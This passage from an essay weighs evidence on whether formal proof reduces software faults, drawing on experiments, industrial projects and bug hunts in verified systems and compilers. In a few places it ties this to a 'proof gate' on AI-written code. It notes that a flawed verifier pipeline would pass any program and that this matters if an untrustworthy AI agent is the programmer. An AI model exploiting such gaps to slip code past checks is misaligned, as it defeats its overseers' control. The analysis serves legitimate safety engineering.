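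Sobel and Clarkson (2003), in *Response to “Comments on ‘Formal methods application’”*, maintained that their experiment was valid. They attributed many of the supposed faults to their critics' misunderstanding and called the others inherent in an educational experiment. Berry and Tichy had already conceded part of this, since a university cannot force students to take a course in formal methods. But the difference in motivation, even if unavoidable, could have produced the result. Even if we take the result at face value, it concerns specification. The formal-methods teams handed in specifications of varying completeness, and a fully formal derivation of the program came only from four students who volunteered for it after the experiment had ended.

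#### Teams that could not run their programs

An older experiment avoided the problem of volunteers by giving everyone in a class the same method. In *Cleanroom software development*, Selby, Basili and Baker (1986) studied an IBM approach in which developers may not run their own programs. Instead, they read the code and reason about it until they have convinced themselves and each other that it is right. An independent tester then runs the program on randomly chosen inputs that imitate real use.

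At the University of Maryland, ten teams used Cleanroom in the autumn of 1982, and five teams in the 1983 class worked in a more conventional way, running and debugging their code. Most teams had three members, and the students averaged 1.6 years of professional experience. Each team had six weeks to write an email system, and the systems were between about 800 and 2,300 lines long. An independent tester gave all 15 teams results during development, then ran 50 simulated user sessions on each system at the end.

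| Average per team | Cleanroom | Usual methods | Significance, all teams | Significance, without the one-person team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required functions delivered | 82.5% | 60.0% | 0.088 | 0.197 |
| Sessions passed, ignoring repeats of a failure already seen | 92.5% | 80.8% | 0.055 | 0.128 |
| Sessions passed, counting every failure | 78.7% | 59.2% | 0.134 | 0.285 |
| Scheduled releases made | 4.1 | 2.6 | 0.006 | 0.015 |

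Each significance figure is the probability of a difference at least this large in Cleanroom's favour if the method had no effect. The third row matters most for operational risk because it counts repeated failures, which affect users each time they occur. On that measure, the failure rate was 21% of sessions for Cleanroom teams and 41% for the others, but teams within each group varied so much that a gap this large could easily have arisen by chance. Cleanroom teams also had relatively more repeated failures, which Selby and colleagues take as a sign that the teams had reviewed some parts of their systems less carefully than others.

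The last column shows how much the result depends on a single team. The 1983 class did not divide evenly by three, so one experienced professional worked alone and did rather badly. Without that person, only the difference in releases remains convincing. Selby and colleagues also report that the evidence for Cleanroom is stronger when they compare only the best 60% of teams in each group. That comparison deserves little weight because it selects teams by the outcome it is meant to explain.

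In other respects, Selby and colleagues took more care than Sobel and Clarkson. They ran the Cleanroom class first so that its students would not see themselves as competing with an established method. The groups had similar grades and experience. But the classes differed in more than their method, because Baker was teaching the course for the second time in 1983 and covered modular design earlier. Selby and colleagues expected this to favour the usual methods, which would make Cleanroom's lead more impressive. They did not record how much effort the teams put in.

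IBM's description of Cleanroom includes formal verification, but the student teams mostly relied on reading code, walking each other through it and holding inspections. The experiment is closer to a test of careful reasoning without proof. Its results are too uncertain to show that such reasoning halves the failure rate, but they are a reason not to assume the effect is small. Any trial of a proof gate therefore needs a comparison group that reviews its code just as thoroughly.

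### Searching the same program for faults

When several teams examine the same program, differences in how they would have designed it don't affect the results. The experiment measures how well each method finds faults, which is only indirectly related to how often the finished system fails.

Brat, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, in *Experimental Evaluation of Verification and Validation Tools on Martian Rover Software*, compared methods on the program that carries out plans for K9, an experimental NASA rover. The full program had about 35,000 lines. They translated its core into 7,300 lines of Java and planted faults that the developers had made and corrected during the original work. Ten of these could affect the results. Some were deadlocks, in which parts of the program wait for each other forever. One was a data race, in which two parts use the same memory at the same time and at least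 one changes it. The rest made the rover carry out a plan incorrectly.

Four two-person teams each spent 16 hours on each of three versions of the program. One team used ordinary testing and another used model checking. A third used runtime analysis, in which a tool watches the program run and checks whether a different order of events could have caused a deadlock or a race. The fourth team used static analysis, but its tool needed a version in C and looked for different faults, so Brat and colleagues left it out of the comparison.

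| Planted fault | Testing | Runtime analysis | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple deadlock | Found | Found | Found |
| Subtle deadlock | Missed | Found | Found |
| Most complex deadlock | Missed | Missed, since the tool cannot detect this kind | Found |
| Data race | Missed | Found in all three versions | Found only in the last version |
| Faults in carrying out plans | Missed two that malformed plans would have exposed | Best result | Better than testing |

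The results for deadlocks and races are unsurprising, because these faults appear only when events happen in an unlucky order. A tester has little control over that order, whereas model checking explores many orders systematically. Here, however, model checking could find faults but could not prove that none remained, because the program was too large for it to search every state and the team had simplified the treatment of time in a way that might have hidden some errors.

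Besides planted faults, the teams reported 18 that nobody had known about. Model checking found two of these, and another team also found each of them. Testing and runtime analysis found the rest. Brat and colleagues couldn't tell whether the 18 were all distinct, so they excluded them when judging the methods. The decision is understandable, but it removed the results most favourable to testing. A project manager who wanted to find as many new faults as possible might well have preferred the testers to the model checkers.

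Some of the success credited to the tools came from the people using them. The runtime-analysis team found many of the plan faults by printing the rover's actions and comparing them with the plan, as the testers did. One member read the code so closely that he understood it almost as well as its developer. The static-analysis team had to read code carefully to sort genuine warnings from false ones, and while doing this it found four errors of a kind that its tool can't detect. Those errors are evidence for the indirect benefit that Johnson and Butler expected from formal methods. The testers mostly tested the program without examining its code.

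Brat and colleagues write that their results cannot support statistically valid conclusions. Two people used each method, and the organisers assigned participants the method they knew best, so the model-checking pair included someone who had helped to develop the model checker. With only eight participants, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the method from the participants' skill. Setting up, running and interpreting even this small experiment took about a year of one person's work, which may partly explain why such experiments are rare.

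#### Twelve errors against none

*Software Model Checking Takes Off* (Miller, Whalen and Cofer, 2010) describes a comparison sponsored by the US Air Force Research Laboratory in the first phase of CerTA FCS, a programme on certifying flight-control software. Two teams checked the part of an unmanned aircraft's software that decides which of three copies of a sensor to trust when they disagree. A Lockheed Martin team tested it against the requirements. A Rockwell Collins team turned the same requirements into 62 formal properties and used a model checker to search every reachable state of the design, up to 60 trillion states for the largest component. The model-checking team found 12 errors and the testing team found none.

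This is the only experiment of the five in which the formal method could show that a property always held, at least for the design as the team modelled it. The errors, however, varied in importance. *Toward Practical Formal Analysis of Flight Control Systems* (Storm, 2009) gives Lockheed Martin's assessment of each error and of which ones a full test programme would probably have found.

| Errors from model checking | Number | Likely to be found by a full test programme |
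|---|---|---|
| Severity 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Severity 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Led to a change in the requirements | 2 | No estimate |
| Requirement not yet implemented in this version | 3 | No estimate |
| Redundant | 1 | No estimate |

Only severities 1 and 2 affect the safety of flight, so none of the 12 errors would have endangered the aircraft. Lockheed Martin estimated that, against a full test programme, formal methods' lead of 12 errors to none would shrink to three faults of moderate severity and two useful changes to the requirements. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the testing was not comprehensive, but add that many of the errors involved intermittent failures, or several failures close together, which would be very hard to provoke in a test.

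Both teams concluded that model checking was more cost-effective than testing, but the published accounts differ on how much time and effort each method took. Miller and colleagues write that testing took almost half as much time as model checking. Storm's slides appear to show testing taking 60% of the total effort and model checking 40%. The hours also covered different work, since those for model checking included diagnosing and correcting the errors it found. Rockwell Collins had helped develop the tools its team used, so it had an interest in the result and more practice with the method.

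In both this comparison and the rover study, model checking found faults that depend on rare timing or unusual combinations of events, and testing missed them. Removing such rare faults may barely change the failure rate but could still prevent an expensive failure or an attack.

The teams examined a part of the aircraft's software that consists almost entirely of true-or-false values and short lists of options, which model checkers handle well. In the second phase of CerTA FCS, Rockwell Collins turned to a component that does repeated calculations on a grid of floating-point numbers, the approximate decimals that computers use for most scientific work. To analyse it, the team had to convert the numbers into a simpler form and lost some precision. The analysis could still find errors but could no longer guarantee that the component was correct. Trained neural networks consist mainly of this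 kind of arithmetic on a vastly larger scale, so success with the sensor logic gives little reason to expect the same with an AI model.

### How the groups got their methods

Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2020) describe strong evidence for the usefulness of formal methods as scarce, largely anecdotal, and rarely drawn from comparative studies. Sobel and Clarkson's elevator experiment is one of the few comparative examples they name. All five experiments date from when people had to write proofs themselves, and the badge-reader team gave up on proof for lack of time. AI agents that write proofs may remove that obstacle, but an experiment in which nobody finished a proof doesn't show what effect a finished proof would have had.

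| Experiment | How each group got its method | Was anything proved? | Outcome | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badge reader | The customer hired two companies, each a specialist in its method | No | Reliability of 0.77 with formal methods and 0.56 without | More engineering hours and stronger staff, with only one company per method |
| Elevator simulation | Students chose their courses | No sign of it during the experiment | All 6 formal-methods programs passed the tests, against 5 of 11 others | Abler and more motivated students chose formal methods |
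| Cleanroom | By class, a year apart | No machine-checked proofs | 79% of sessions passed with Cleanroom and 59% without, counting every failure | Chance, and one weak one-person team in the comparison group |
| Mars rover | Organisers matched people to the method they knew best | No; model checking searched only part of the program | Model checking and runtime analysis found more of the planted deadlocks and races than testing | Individual skill, with two people per method |
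| CerTA FCS | Each company used its own method | Yes, properties of a model of the design | 12 errors from model checking and none from testing | The testing was not a full test programme |

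## Fault counts from industrial projects

Some companies have finished the proofs that most of the experimental teams never attempted. A few also recorded the faults they found, at what stage they found them, and how much effort each stage took. Their programs were much larger than those in the experiments. But a company normally builds a product only once, so there is rarely a version made without formal methods to compare it with. Analysts have to find a comparison within the project or use one from other companies.

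### SHOLIS, a naval helicopter system

The Ship Helicopter Operating Limits Information System, or SHOLIS, advises a ship's crew whether a helicopter can safely take off or land. It raises an alarm if sensor readings are outside the limits for that type of helicopter. Praxis, a British firm that specialised in formal methods, wrote the software for the Ministry of Defence under a standard that required formal specification and proof. The work took 19 person-years and produced about 27,000 lines of code, plus 74,000 lines of annotations for the analysis tools.

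*Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* (King, Hammond and colleagues, 2000) describes how the team proved properties of both the specification and the code. Engineers wrote the specification in Z, a mathematical notation, and completed about 150 proofs on it, which filled 500 pages. Most of these checked that the specification gave a consistent result for every input it was meant to cover. Later, a tool generated about 9,000 proof obligations from the code. Some 3,100 concerned whether the safety-critical code did what the specification required, and the other 5,900 concerned errors such as division by zero and overflow (the fault in the refund function). Software proved 6,800 of the obligations automatically, and engineers handled nearly all the rest with an interactive proof tool.

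The team recorded 330 faults. A seminar slide, *Fault Breakdown*, gives the share of faults and effort for each phase. We can use these shares to calculate how many faults each checking phase found per person-month.

| Phase, in rough order | Share of faults found | Share of effort | Faults per person-month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 3.25% | 5% | |
| Specification proof | 16% | 2.5% | 9.3 |
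| High-level design | 1.5% | 2% | |
| Detailed design, coding and informal tests | 26.25% | 17% | |
| Unit tests, of small parts of the program separately | 15.75% | 25% | 0.9 |
| Integration tests | 1.25% | 1% | 1.8 |
| Code proof | 5.25% | 4.5% | 1.7 |
| System validation tests | 21.5% | 9.5% | 3.3 |
| Acceptance tests | 1.25% | 1.5% | 1.2 |
| Other, including management and training | 8% | 32% | |

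On SHOLIS, specification proof found about as many faults as unit testing with a tenth of the effort. Part of this advantage comes from being done earlier. Suppose a program has 100 faults, and two methods each catch half of the remaining faults with the same effort. The first method used will find 50 and the second will find 25, though they are equally effective. Specification proof came before all the testing, whereas most of the code proof came after a lot of unit testing. This order makes specification proof look more effective than it was and code proof look less effective.

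King and colleagues also report a comparison that largely avoids this problem. While two engineers worked on the specification proofs, an independent team at Praxis used the same specification to write about 300 pages of system tests. Both teams had already reviewed the specification. Over the same period and with similar effort, the provers found 50 faults in it and the test writers found four. The difference is impressive, but the test writers' main job was to write tests, so a fairer comparison would have used a team told to search the specification for faults without proving anything.

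Engineers found some of the 50 faults through careful reading rather than a failed proof. King and colleagues sorted 32 of the faults by type. In 22, the specification contradicted itself, missed a case or left out necessary information about earlier events. In the other ten, nearly a third of those sorted, the specification was consistent but asked for the wrong thing or was too loose. The proofs would have succeeded despite these ten mistakes, but the engineers noticed them because they had to understand each operation thoroughly to prove anything about it.

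The effort figures also leave out the work of writing the Z specification, because Praxis would have written one anyway, though most companies would not. If we count the entire specification phase as proof effort, the yield drops to about three faults per person-month, roughly the same as system validation testing. These proofs also would not have satisfied a proof gate, because the engineers argued the main steps by hand and no machine checked them.

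#### What the code proofs found

The machine-assisted proofs about the code found only about 17 faults. Most were overflows and similar errors that could occur only in very unlikely circumstances, so removing them may have barely changed the failure rate. A more serious one was found when a proof about the main control loop failed. Once the developer understood why, he could put the test installation into a clearly invalid state by pressing a few buttons.

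Unit and integration testing found several faults that could have appeared in realistic use. Some were in two small but critical calculations, where the proof tool could not reason precisely about rounding errors. King and colleagues checked a few of the other unit-test faults and confirmed that code proof would have exposed them if done first. Code proof could therefore have replaced some, but not all, of the unit testing. Code proof would also be cheaper today. Chapman (2016), in *systemsafety Digest, Vol 44, Issue 32*, recalls that the tools ran on a single-core workstation that the whole company shared.

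System validation testing found about 71 faults, many of them from the requirements or from mistakes in translating the requirements into Z. A proof that the code met the Z specification could not have revealed these faults. *Dear Sir, Yours faithfully* (Amey, 2004), a Praxis engineer's account of formal methods, mentions a requirement that SHOLIS keep working while somebody removed and replaced its circuit boards. Z could not express this, and problems with requirements of this kind emerged only in acceptance testing.

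Because the proofs showed that overflow and similar errors could not happen, the engineers switched off the compiler's automatic checks for them to make SHOLIS fast enough. This was reasonable, but if one of the proofs had been wrong, nothing would have caught an overflow or similar error while the program ran. In the earlier formula, that possibility contributes to h, the loss from the checks a company gives up.

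Amey reports that nobody found an error during sea trials and initial deployment, but he does not say how long the system ran. King and colleagues had not analysed how severe the faults were, and stress that SHOLIS was a commercial project, not an experiment.

### CDIS, an air traffic information system

Praxis also built CDIS, which displays flight, weather and airport information to air traffic controllers in London, and delivered it in 1992. The engineers specified most of its functions formally, then designed some modules with formal notations and others informally. This allows a comparison of formal and informal design within one product, with the same company and customer.

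Praxis opened its records to outside researchers. *Investigating the influence of formal methods* (Pfleeger and Hatton, 1997) analyses about 3,000 fault reports from before delivery and the changes made after it. *The Application of Software Metrics to the area of Formal Specification* (Finney, 1998) sets out the main figures from that study.

| | Formally designed modules | Informally designed modules |
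|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 102,326 | 78,278 |
| Changes due to faults before delivery, per thousand lines | 19.6 | 21.0 |
| Share of modules changed before delivery | 78% | 71% |
| Faults found in unit tests, per module | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Changes after delivery, per thousand lines | 0.58 | 1.61 |

Before delivery, the formally and informally designed modules needed changes at almost the same rate. Afterwards, the informally designed modules needed nearly three times as many. For the formally designed modules, 2.9% of changes came after delivery, compared with 7.1% for the others. So the formal designs don't seem to have started with fewer faults, but testing left fewer in them. Lecture notes on the study by Tian (2014), in *Empirical Software Engineering*, list a system that was easy to test as one of the indirect benefits of formal methods. If easier testing explains the difference,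 a company that adopted formal design and cut its testing might lose the benefit.

With 185 changes after delivery, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But Finney points out that Praxis used formal design mainly for the critical modules and gave those modules to its best developers. It used informal design for the user interface, where people readily notice faults such as a misplaced number and will probably report them. A rare fault in the network software may go unnoticed for years. Any of these differences could have led to fewer reported faults in the formally designed code, even if the formal notation didn't help.

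Tian calls the study inconclusive, with some indications in favour of formal methods. Finney concludes that it gives no quantitative evidence that formal design alone produces better code, and that high reliability required formal specification, inspection and good testing together. Pfleeger and Hatton themselves warn that evaluating a method only after using it makes careful analysis difficult, if not impossible. CDIS is evidence about formal specification and design rather than proof, since its engineers proved very little. They attempted some proofs about the network software and found a problem with simultaneous events that, according to Finney, testing would not have revealed.

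Praxis describes the result more confidently. Amey puts the defect rate of the delivered software at about 0.75 faults per thousand lines, which he calls nearly ten times better than comparable air traffic systems. The outside researchers counted 185 code changes by June 1994, or about 1.0 per thousand lines, and 273 reported problems, or about 1.5 per thousand. Praxis may have counted faults differently or over another period. Even if 0.75 is right, it is an average across both groups of modules, so we can't tell from it what formal design contributed.

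### Praxis's later projects and the C-130J

Praxis's reported defect rates continued to fall. *Realising the Benefits of Formal Methods* (Hall, 2007) gives 0.75 defects per thousand lines of code for 1992, 0.22 for 1997 and less than 0.1 for projects from 1999 onwards. Hall led the CDIS project, so he was reporting on methods he had helped to develop. He compares a rate of 0.04, from a security system for smart cards, with published averages for companies at each level of the Capability Maturity Model, which range from 7.5 at Level 1 to 1.05 at Level 5, the highest. This would put Praxis's defect rate at about 1/26 of the Level 5 average.

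Such comparisons are weak evidence for any particular method. The number of faults users report depends on how many users there are, how long they run the system and what they do with it, and Hall doesn't adjust for any of this. He also compares one of Praxis's best projects with an average for other firms. The smart-card system's warranty gave the customer a good reason to report faults, but it covered departures from the specification, so the figure may omit some errors in the specification itself. Hall does mention one such error that survived into operation.

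Hall attributes the low rates less to proof than to early precision, continual process improvement and the pressure that a formal specification puts on engineers to keep a system simple. He writes that proving programs correct addresses "the least important part of the whole process", because earlier work largely determines quality.

Amey makes a still larger claim about the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport aircraft. Programmers wrote its mission computer's software in SPARK, the restricted programming language that Praxis also used for SHOLIS, from a specification laid out in precise tables. According to Amey, the code's quality was "one or two orders of magnitude" better than that of comparable flight-critical software, and development cost a quarter of what Lockheed expected. He gives no fault counts, and his estimate ranges from ten to 100 times better. Praxis sold SPARK's tools,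 so it had a commercial interest in the result.

Amey's explanation is more useful than his figures. He says that using SPARK forced programmers to question anything unclear in the specification, and that finding faults early nearly eliminated the expensive retesting that follows each correction. Both effects could reduce failures or costs even if nobody finished a proof. To know how much SPARK itself added, we would need fault counts from a team that asked the same questions while using an ordinary programming language.

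### IBM's claims for CICS

CICS is an IBM system that banks, airlines and other companies use to process transactions. In the 1980s IBM worked with Oxford University to specify parts of a new version in Z. IBM later claimed that customers reported 2.5 times fewer problems in the Z-specified code and that using Z had cut the release's development cost by 9%. IBM and Oxford shared a Queen's Award for Technological Achievement in 1992, and advocates of formal methods often cited the project.

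When Finney examined the published accounts, she could not tell exactly what IBM had compared. About 37,000 lines of code came from Z specifications and designs. The comparison group might have been about 220,000 lines of other new and modified code, or 768,000 lines including unchanged code from earlier versions. The main graph had no scale on its vertical axis. IBM had not chosen the Z modules at random, and experts from Oxford helped the people who worked on them.

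The customer reports covered only the first eight months after release, when many customers had not yet installed the new version. Finney argues that the old code would inevitably attract more problem reports because customers used it more. This is plausible, but the old code had also had years of correction, which could bias the comparison the other way. Without separate figures for old and new code, we can't tell which effect was larger.

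The cost saving is even less certain. IBM estimated it from the programmer-days it would otherwise have spent fixing problems, and Finney suspects that the estimate ignored the extra time spent on training and writing specifications. CICS also provides little evidence about proof, because the engineers wrote specifications and one or two levels of design in Z but did very little proof and mostly did not formally connect one stage to the next.

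### Philips's X-ray systems

Philips Healthcare provides better data. *Evaluating the effect of a lightweight formal technique in industry* (Osaiweran, Schuts and colleagues, 2015) covers two new parts of the software for an X-ray machine used to guide surgery. Five developers described the control logic in tables that listed the response to every event in every state. A model checker then searched for deadlocks, forbidden calls between components and departures from each component's stated interface. Once a design passed, the tool generated its code. The same team wrote the remaining code by hand.

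| | Lines of generated code | Defects per thousand lines | Lines of handwritten code | Defects per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray request controller | 14,006 | 0.93 | 5,784 | 1.73 |
| Adapter to other subsystems | 25,238 | 0.04 | 9,489 | 1.90 |
| Both | 39,244 | 0.36 | 15,273 | 1.83 |

Overall, the handwritten code had five times as many defects per thousand lines. But these defects were found during in-house testing, and Osaiweran and colleagues do not report failures in hospitals.

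Comparing faults per line also favors generated code, because it is usually longer than handwritten code that does the same job. Osaiweran and colleagues cite a project whose developers estimated that 8,000 generated lines would have taken 3,500 by hand, and another in which 158,000 generated lines would have taken about 60,000. If Philips's generated code was longer by similar factors, its overall advantage falls from five times to about two, and for the request controller the handwritten code comes out slightly better. The handwritten code also did different work, mostly handling data and connecting the generated components to other software.

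The model checker missed 13 defects in the controller's generated code. None was a deadlock or a forbidden call, the kinds of fault that the tool checked for. They came from behaviour that nobody had set it up to check. For instance, after a user pressed and released several pedals, the X-ray might stop when it should have resumed. In the earlier formula, e was close to one for the faults the tool covered, but c, the share of faults it covered, was limited.

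The technique works only for control logic whose decisions depend on which event arrives, not on the data that comes with it. The refund function is outside that scope because it has to compare amounts of money, and a language model is much further outside it.

Philips's figures also cast doubt on comparisons with industry averages, because the team's ordinary handwritten code would look remarkably effective by that standard too. It had 1.83 defects per thousand lines. Osaiweran and colleagues cite published ranges as high as 30 to 50 for traditional development, and the company's own limit for internally delivered code was six.

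### Proof tools on code written without them

In each of these projects, engineers adopted the formal method before or while writing the code. A company with an existing product faces a harder task. *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase (Experience report)* (Li, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes how a research group at BAE Systems, a defence company, tried to add formal methods tools to a large C++ program. Unit tests and commercial code scanners already checked each change to the program.

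The group surveyed 13 tools and examined six of them in more detail, along with a conventional code checker. Together, the analysis tools produced more than 160,000 warnings, about 40,000 of them in library code. Many flagged only a possible fault, so someone would have had to check them by hand. On a small program with several known faults, one tool gave 17 warnings but missed a memory leak, another gave a single warning, and a third found nothing. Li and colleagues don't report how many of the 160,000 warnings were real faults or whether failures fell afterwards, so the exercise gives no estimate of the effect on risk.

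They had even more difficulty with tools that could prove a function correct. The company's requirements described the whole system, and nobody had specified each function in a form that a tool could use. One tool needed seven lines of annotation to verify a five-line example that added up ten numbers. The engineers objected to learning a new language for this and preferred tools that ran without their help. Li and colleagues suggest that AI assistants could write many of the annotations. But if an assistant infers the specification from the code, the specification may repeat the code's mistakes.

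Companies that add a proof gate to existing software, including AI developers, would probably start closer to BAE's position than to Praxis's. They would have to write specifications and perhaps simplify the code before much of it could pass the gate. Any later fall in failures might come from that preparation.

### Would simple code by specialists have few faults anyway?

Perhaps the successful projects had few faults because skilled people wrote small, simple, well-specified programs. We can partly test this by looking at simplicity, specification and skill separately.

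Osaiweran and colleagues rated how hard each of Philips's 20 model-checked components was to understand. When we group the components by rating, the simpler ones have far fewer defects per line of code.

| Rating | Components | Lines of generated code | Defects | Defects per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy or very easy | 13 | 10,375 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Moderate | 5 | 17,799 | 6 | 0.34 |
| Complex | 2 | 11,070 | 7 | 0.63 |

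All these components went through the same model checker, so the sixfold difference must have another cause. Simplicity is the obvious candidate, but one of the two complex components had all seven defects and the other had none, and the raters may already have known where the defects were. The handwritten code has no complexity ratings, so we can't compare the methods on components of equal difficulty.

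Simplicity doesn't explain the CDIS result as easily. Pfleeger and Hatton found that the code was unusually simple throughout, whichever design method the engineers had used, yet the informally designed modules still needed nearly three times as many changes after delivery. The formal specification may have made the entire system simpler. That would be a benefit of formal methods, but it would come from specification rather than proof.

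As with the badge reader, formal specification helped without any proof in a small project at British Aerospace. Two teams with similar backgrounds built the same device for filtering classified messages, and one team added formal specification to the usual process. According to Finney, the engineer who analysed that team's requirements asked about 60 questions, compared with 40 from his counterpart. Nearly all the additional questions concerned data and exceptional conditions. They revealed a case that the customer's requirements had missed, and the conventional team discovered this case only when its finished program failed the other team's tests.

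Skill is harder to rule out. CDIS's best developers worked on the formally designed modules, and SHOLIS's four provers were all experienced mathematicians and software engineers. But Philips's developers had limited skill in formal methods and began with a week's course, so a successful project doesn't always need specialists in proof. Philips's developers may still have been unusually good programmers, but they also wrote the handwritten code.

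SHOLIS is also evidence that specialists' work can start out with many faults. Experienced engineers wrote its specification and two teams reviewed it, yet the provers found 50 faults. Later testing might have caught many of these before the system went to sea. King and colleagues had no version of SHOLIS built without the proofs, so they could not measure how many would have remained.

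## Searching for faults in verified software

Another way to find the faults that remain after a proof is to try to break a program already proved correct. Testers attack it at least as hard as they would attack ordinary software, and record whether each fault lies in the part that the proof covers. The unproved part of the program is a useful comparison because the same team usually wrote it. If that team is simply more careful than most, both parts should have few faults, but if the proof makes the difference, the faults should be concentrated in the unproved part.

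### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several computers, so that the service survives when one breaks. The computers follow a set of rules, called a protocol, to agree on what the data is, and programmers often make mistakes when they implement one. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code, simulated duplicated network messages and interrupted disk writes, and checked whether a fault in one system also existed in the others. One of the four researchers had helped to build Verdi, where they found the most faults.

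| Where the fault was | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Code connecting the proved part to the network, disk and users | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The researchers spent more than eight months looking for faults in the protocols and found none. The connecting code was typically only a few hundred lines long, yet it had 11 faults, nine of which could make a server crash or hang. IronFleet, which left the least code unproved, had no faults in its connecting code.

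One of Verdi's faults let a user insert a second command into a request. Verdi used a line break to mark the end of each command but didn't check whether the user's text contained one. For example, a user could ask for the value stored under key 1, then add a line break and a second command asking for the value under key 2.

| What the user asks for | What the server answers | What the user receives |
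|---|---|---|
| Key 1, with a hidden request for key 2 | Value 1, then value 2 | Value 1; value 2 is left waiting |
| Key 1 | Value 1 | Value 2 |
| Key 2 | Value 2 | Value 1 |
| Key 3 | Value 3 | Value 2 |

From then on, every answer was for the previous question. The protocol still worked correctly, since all the servers agreed on which commands had arrived and in what order. The proof started from the commands as the connecting code delivered them, so it could not show that one of them should not have existed.

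The zero in the first row depends on how Fonseca and colleagues classified another Verdi fault. The lead server crashed when a copy that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up. The crash happened in a function that Verdi's tools had generated from proved code. The function called itself once for each missing request until it used up the memory set aside for such calls. Fonseca and colleagues count this among the connecting-code faults because the proof did not cover memory use. But a user who had heard that the function was verified would probably not have expected it to crash the server.

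#### A proof gate that lets everything through

The faults in IronFleet's tools matter most for a proof gate. IronFleet's build tool ran a verifier on each file and compiled the program if the verifier's report listed no errors. When the prover inside the verifier crashed, the report still began with the number of errors found, and a second line recorded the crash. The build tool read only the first line, so it passed and compiled any program without a warning, even one that asserted something false. IronFleet's distribution also included library files that didn't match the prover and made it crash, so this could happen on an ordinary installation.

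Neither fault was in the part of the verifier that reasons about proofs, so an organisation could use a sound prover and still have a gate that never rejects a program. Fonseca and colleagues recommend submitting programs that ought to fail and confirming that the tools reject them. They also note that the verifier's correctness matters more if the programmer is an adversary, which would apply to a gate meant to stop an untrustworthy AI agent.

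IronFleet's specification also had a gap, since it did not require the server to carry out each request exactly once. The code filtered out duplicate requests, but when the researchers disabled the filter by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. In a refund system, the same change could pay a customer twice whenever the network repeated a message. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission, that exactly-once execution was not part of the property they had set out to prove, and that the application could remove duplicates itself. They added a comment to the code to make this clear.

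#### Protocol faults in unverified systems

For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues went through a year of bug reports from four unverified distributed systems. After they discarded minor bugs, 555 remained. Twelve of these were in the protocol, with at least one in each system. They conclude that verification makes protocols more reliable.

The fault counts support that conclusion less strongly than they appear to. Eight of the 12 protocol faults were in Cassandra, which has 374,000 lines of code and does far more than any of the verified prototypes. LogCabin, which follows the same protocol as Verdi in about 27,000 lines, had one fault where Verdi had none, a difference that could easily be chance. The better evidence is that people deliberately searched the verified protocols for months and found no faults, whereas the 12 faults came from reports that developers and users had already filed.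 Fonseca and colleagues decline to compare the total counts because the unverified systems have many more features and users, and because they didn't search those systems in the same way.

### Random programs for C compilers

Compilers allow a fairer comparison, since they all do the same job and testers can give them the same inputs. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor, so a faulty compiler can put errors into correct programs. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested 11 C compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random programs. Each program has only one correct output. The testers compile it with several compilers and run the results, and if the output from one compiler's version differs from the rest, that compiler is almost certainly wrong. Unlike the refund function's testers, they don't have to work out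 the right answer beforehand.

In three years the team reported more than 325 faults, and it found faults in every compiler it tested. It spent most of its effort on GCC and LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. It also tested CompCert, whose developers have proved that most of its steps preserve the meaning of the program being compiled.

| Stage of the compiler | GCC | LLVM | CompCert |
|---|---|---|---|
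| Front end, which reads the program | 0 | 10 | 6, all in unproved code |
| Middle end, which makes it faster | 49 | 75 | 0 |
| Back end, which produces instructions | 17 | 74 | 2, from an incomplete description of the processor |
| Not classified | 13 | 43 | "A handful" of crashes |

The first fault in CompCert involved a comparison between −1 and a number that could only be 0 or 1. Although −1 is always smaller, CompCert produced code that gave the opposite answer. It had apparently treated −1 as an unsigned number, which turns it into more than four billion. The two back-end faults came from CompCert's specification of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside one instruction. As a result, the compiler sometimes produced a number that didn't fit. The next tool in the chain rejected those instructions, so neither fault could silently produce a wrong program.

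CompCert comes closer than any other case so far to separating the effect of proof from the effect of careful development. Csmith found six faults in the unproved part of CompCert, compared with none in GCC's front end. In the middle end, it found none in CompCert and 49 in GCC. A more careful team would be expected to do better in both parts, so something specific to CompCert's middle end must explain the contrast, and the proof is the obvious candidate.

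Proof isn't the only possible explanation for CompCert's results. CompCert handles less of the C language, and simpler software has fewer places for faults. But Yang and colleagues report that TCC, a very simple compiler, was much buggier than GCC or LLVM, so simplicity alone didn't prevent faults. Unequal testing effort is a minor concern here. The team used about six years of processor time on CompCert, and by early 2011 could no longer make the development version produce wrong code. Their largest controlled experiment on GCC and LLVM, which covered 21 versions, took at most about 2.3 years of processor time, assuming every core was busy.

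Searching for faults remained useful even with a proof. Partly in response to the reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to some of the number conversions where the faults had been. When CompCert later gained support for larger integers, Csmith found more problems. According to a developer's reply to Regehr in *Trust, But Verify*, a blog post by one of the Csmith team, the compiler hit cases that nobody had covered and stopped with an internal error. This is a nuisance for a programmer, but it usually does much less harm than a compiler that finishes normally and produces a wrong program.

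Testing also improved compilers a great deal without any proof. Over the versions that Yang and colleagues examined, both GCC and LLVM became at least 1,000 times less likely to crash on a random program. This figure somewhat overstates the improvement, because the team measured it with Csmith, and the developers had been fixing faults that Csmith reported. The team estimates that each fault cost less than $1,000 to find. A company choosing between a proof and more testing would have to compare the proof with testing of this quality, rather than with the fixed test suites that had missed the faults.

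### File systems that lose data in a crash

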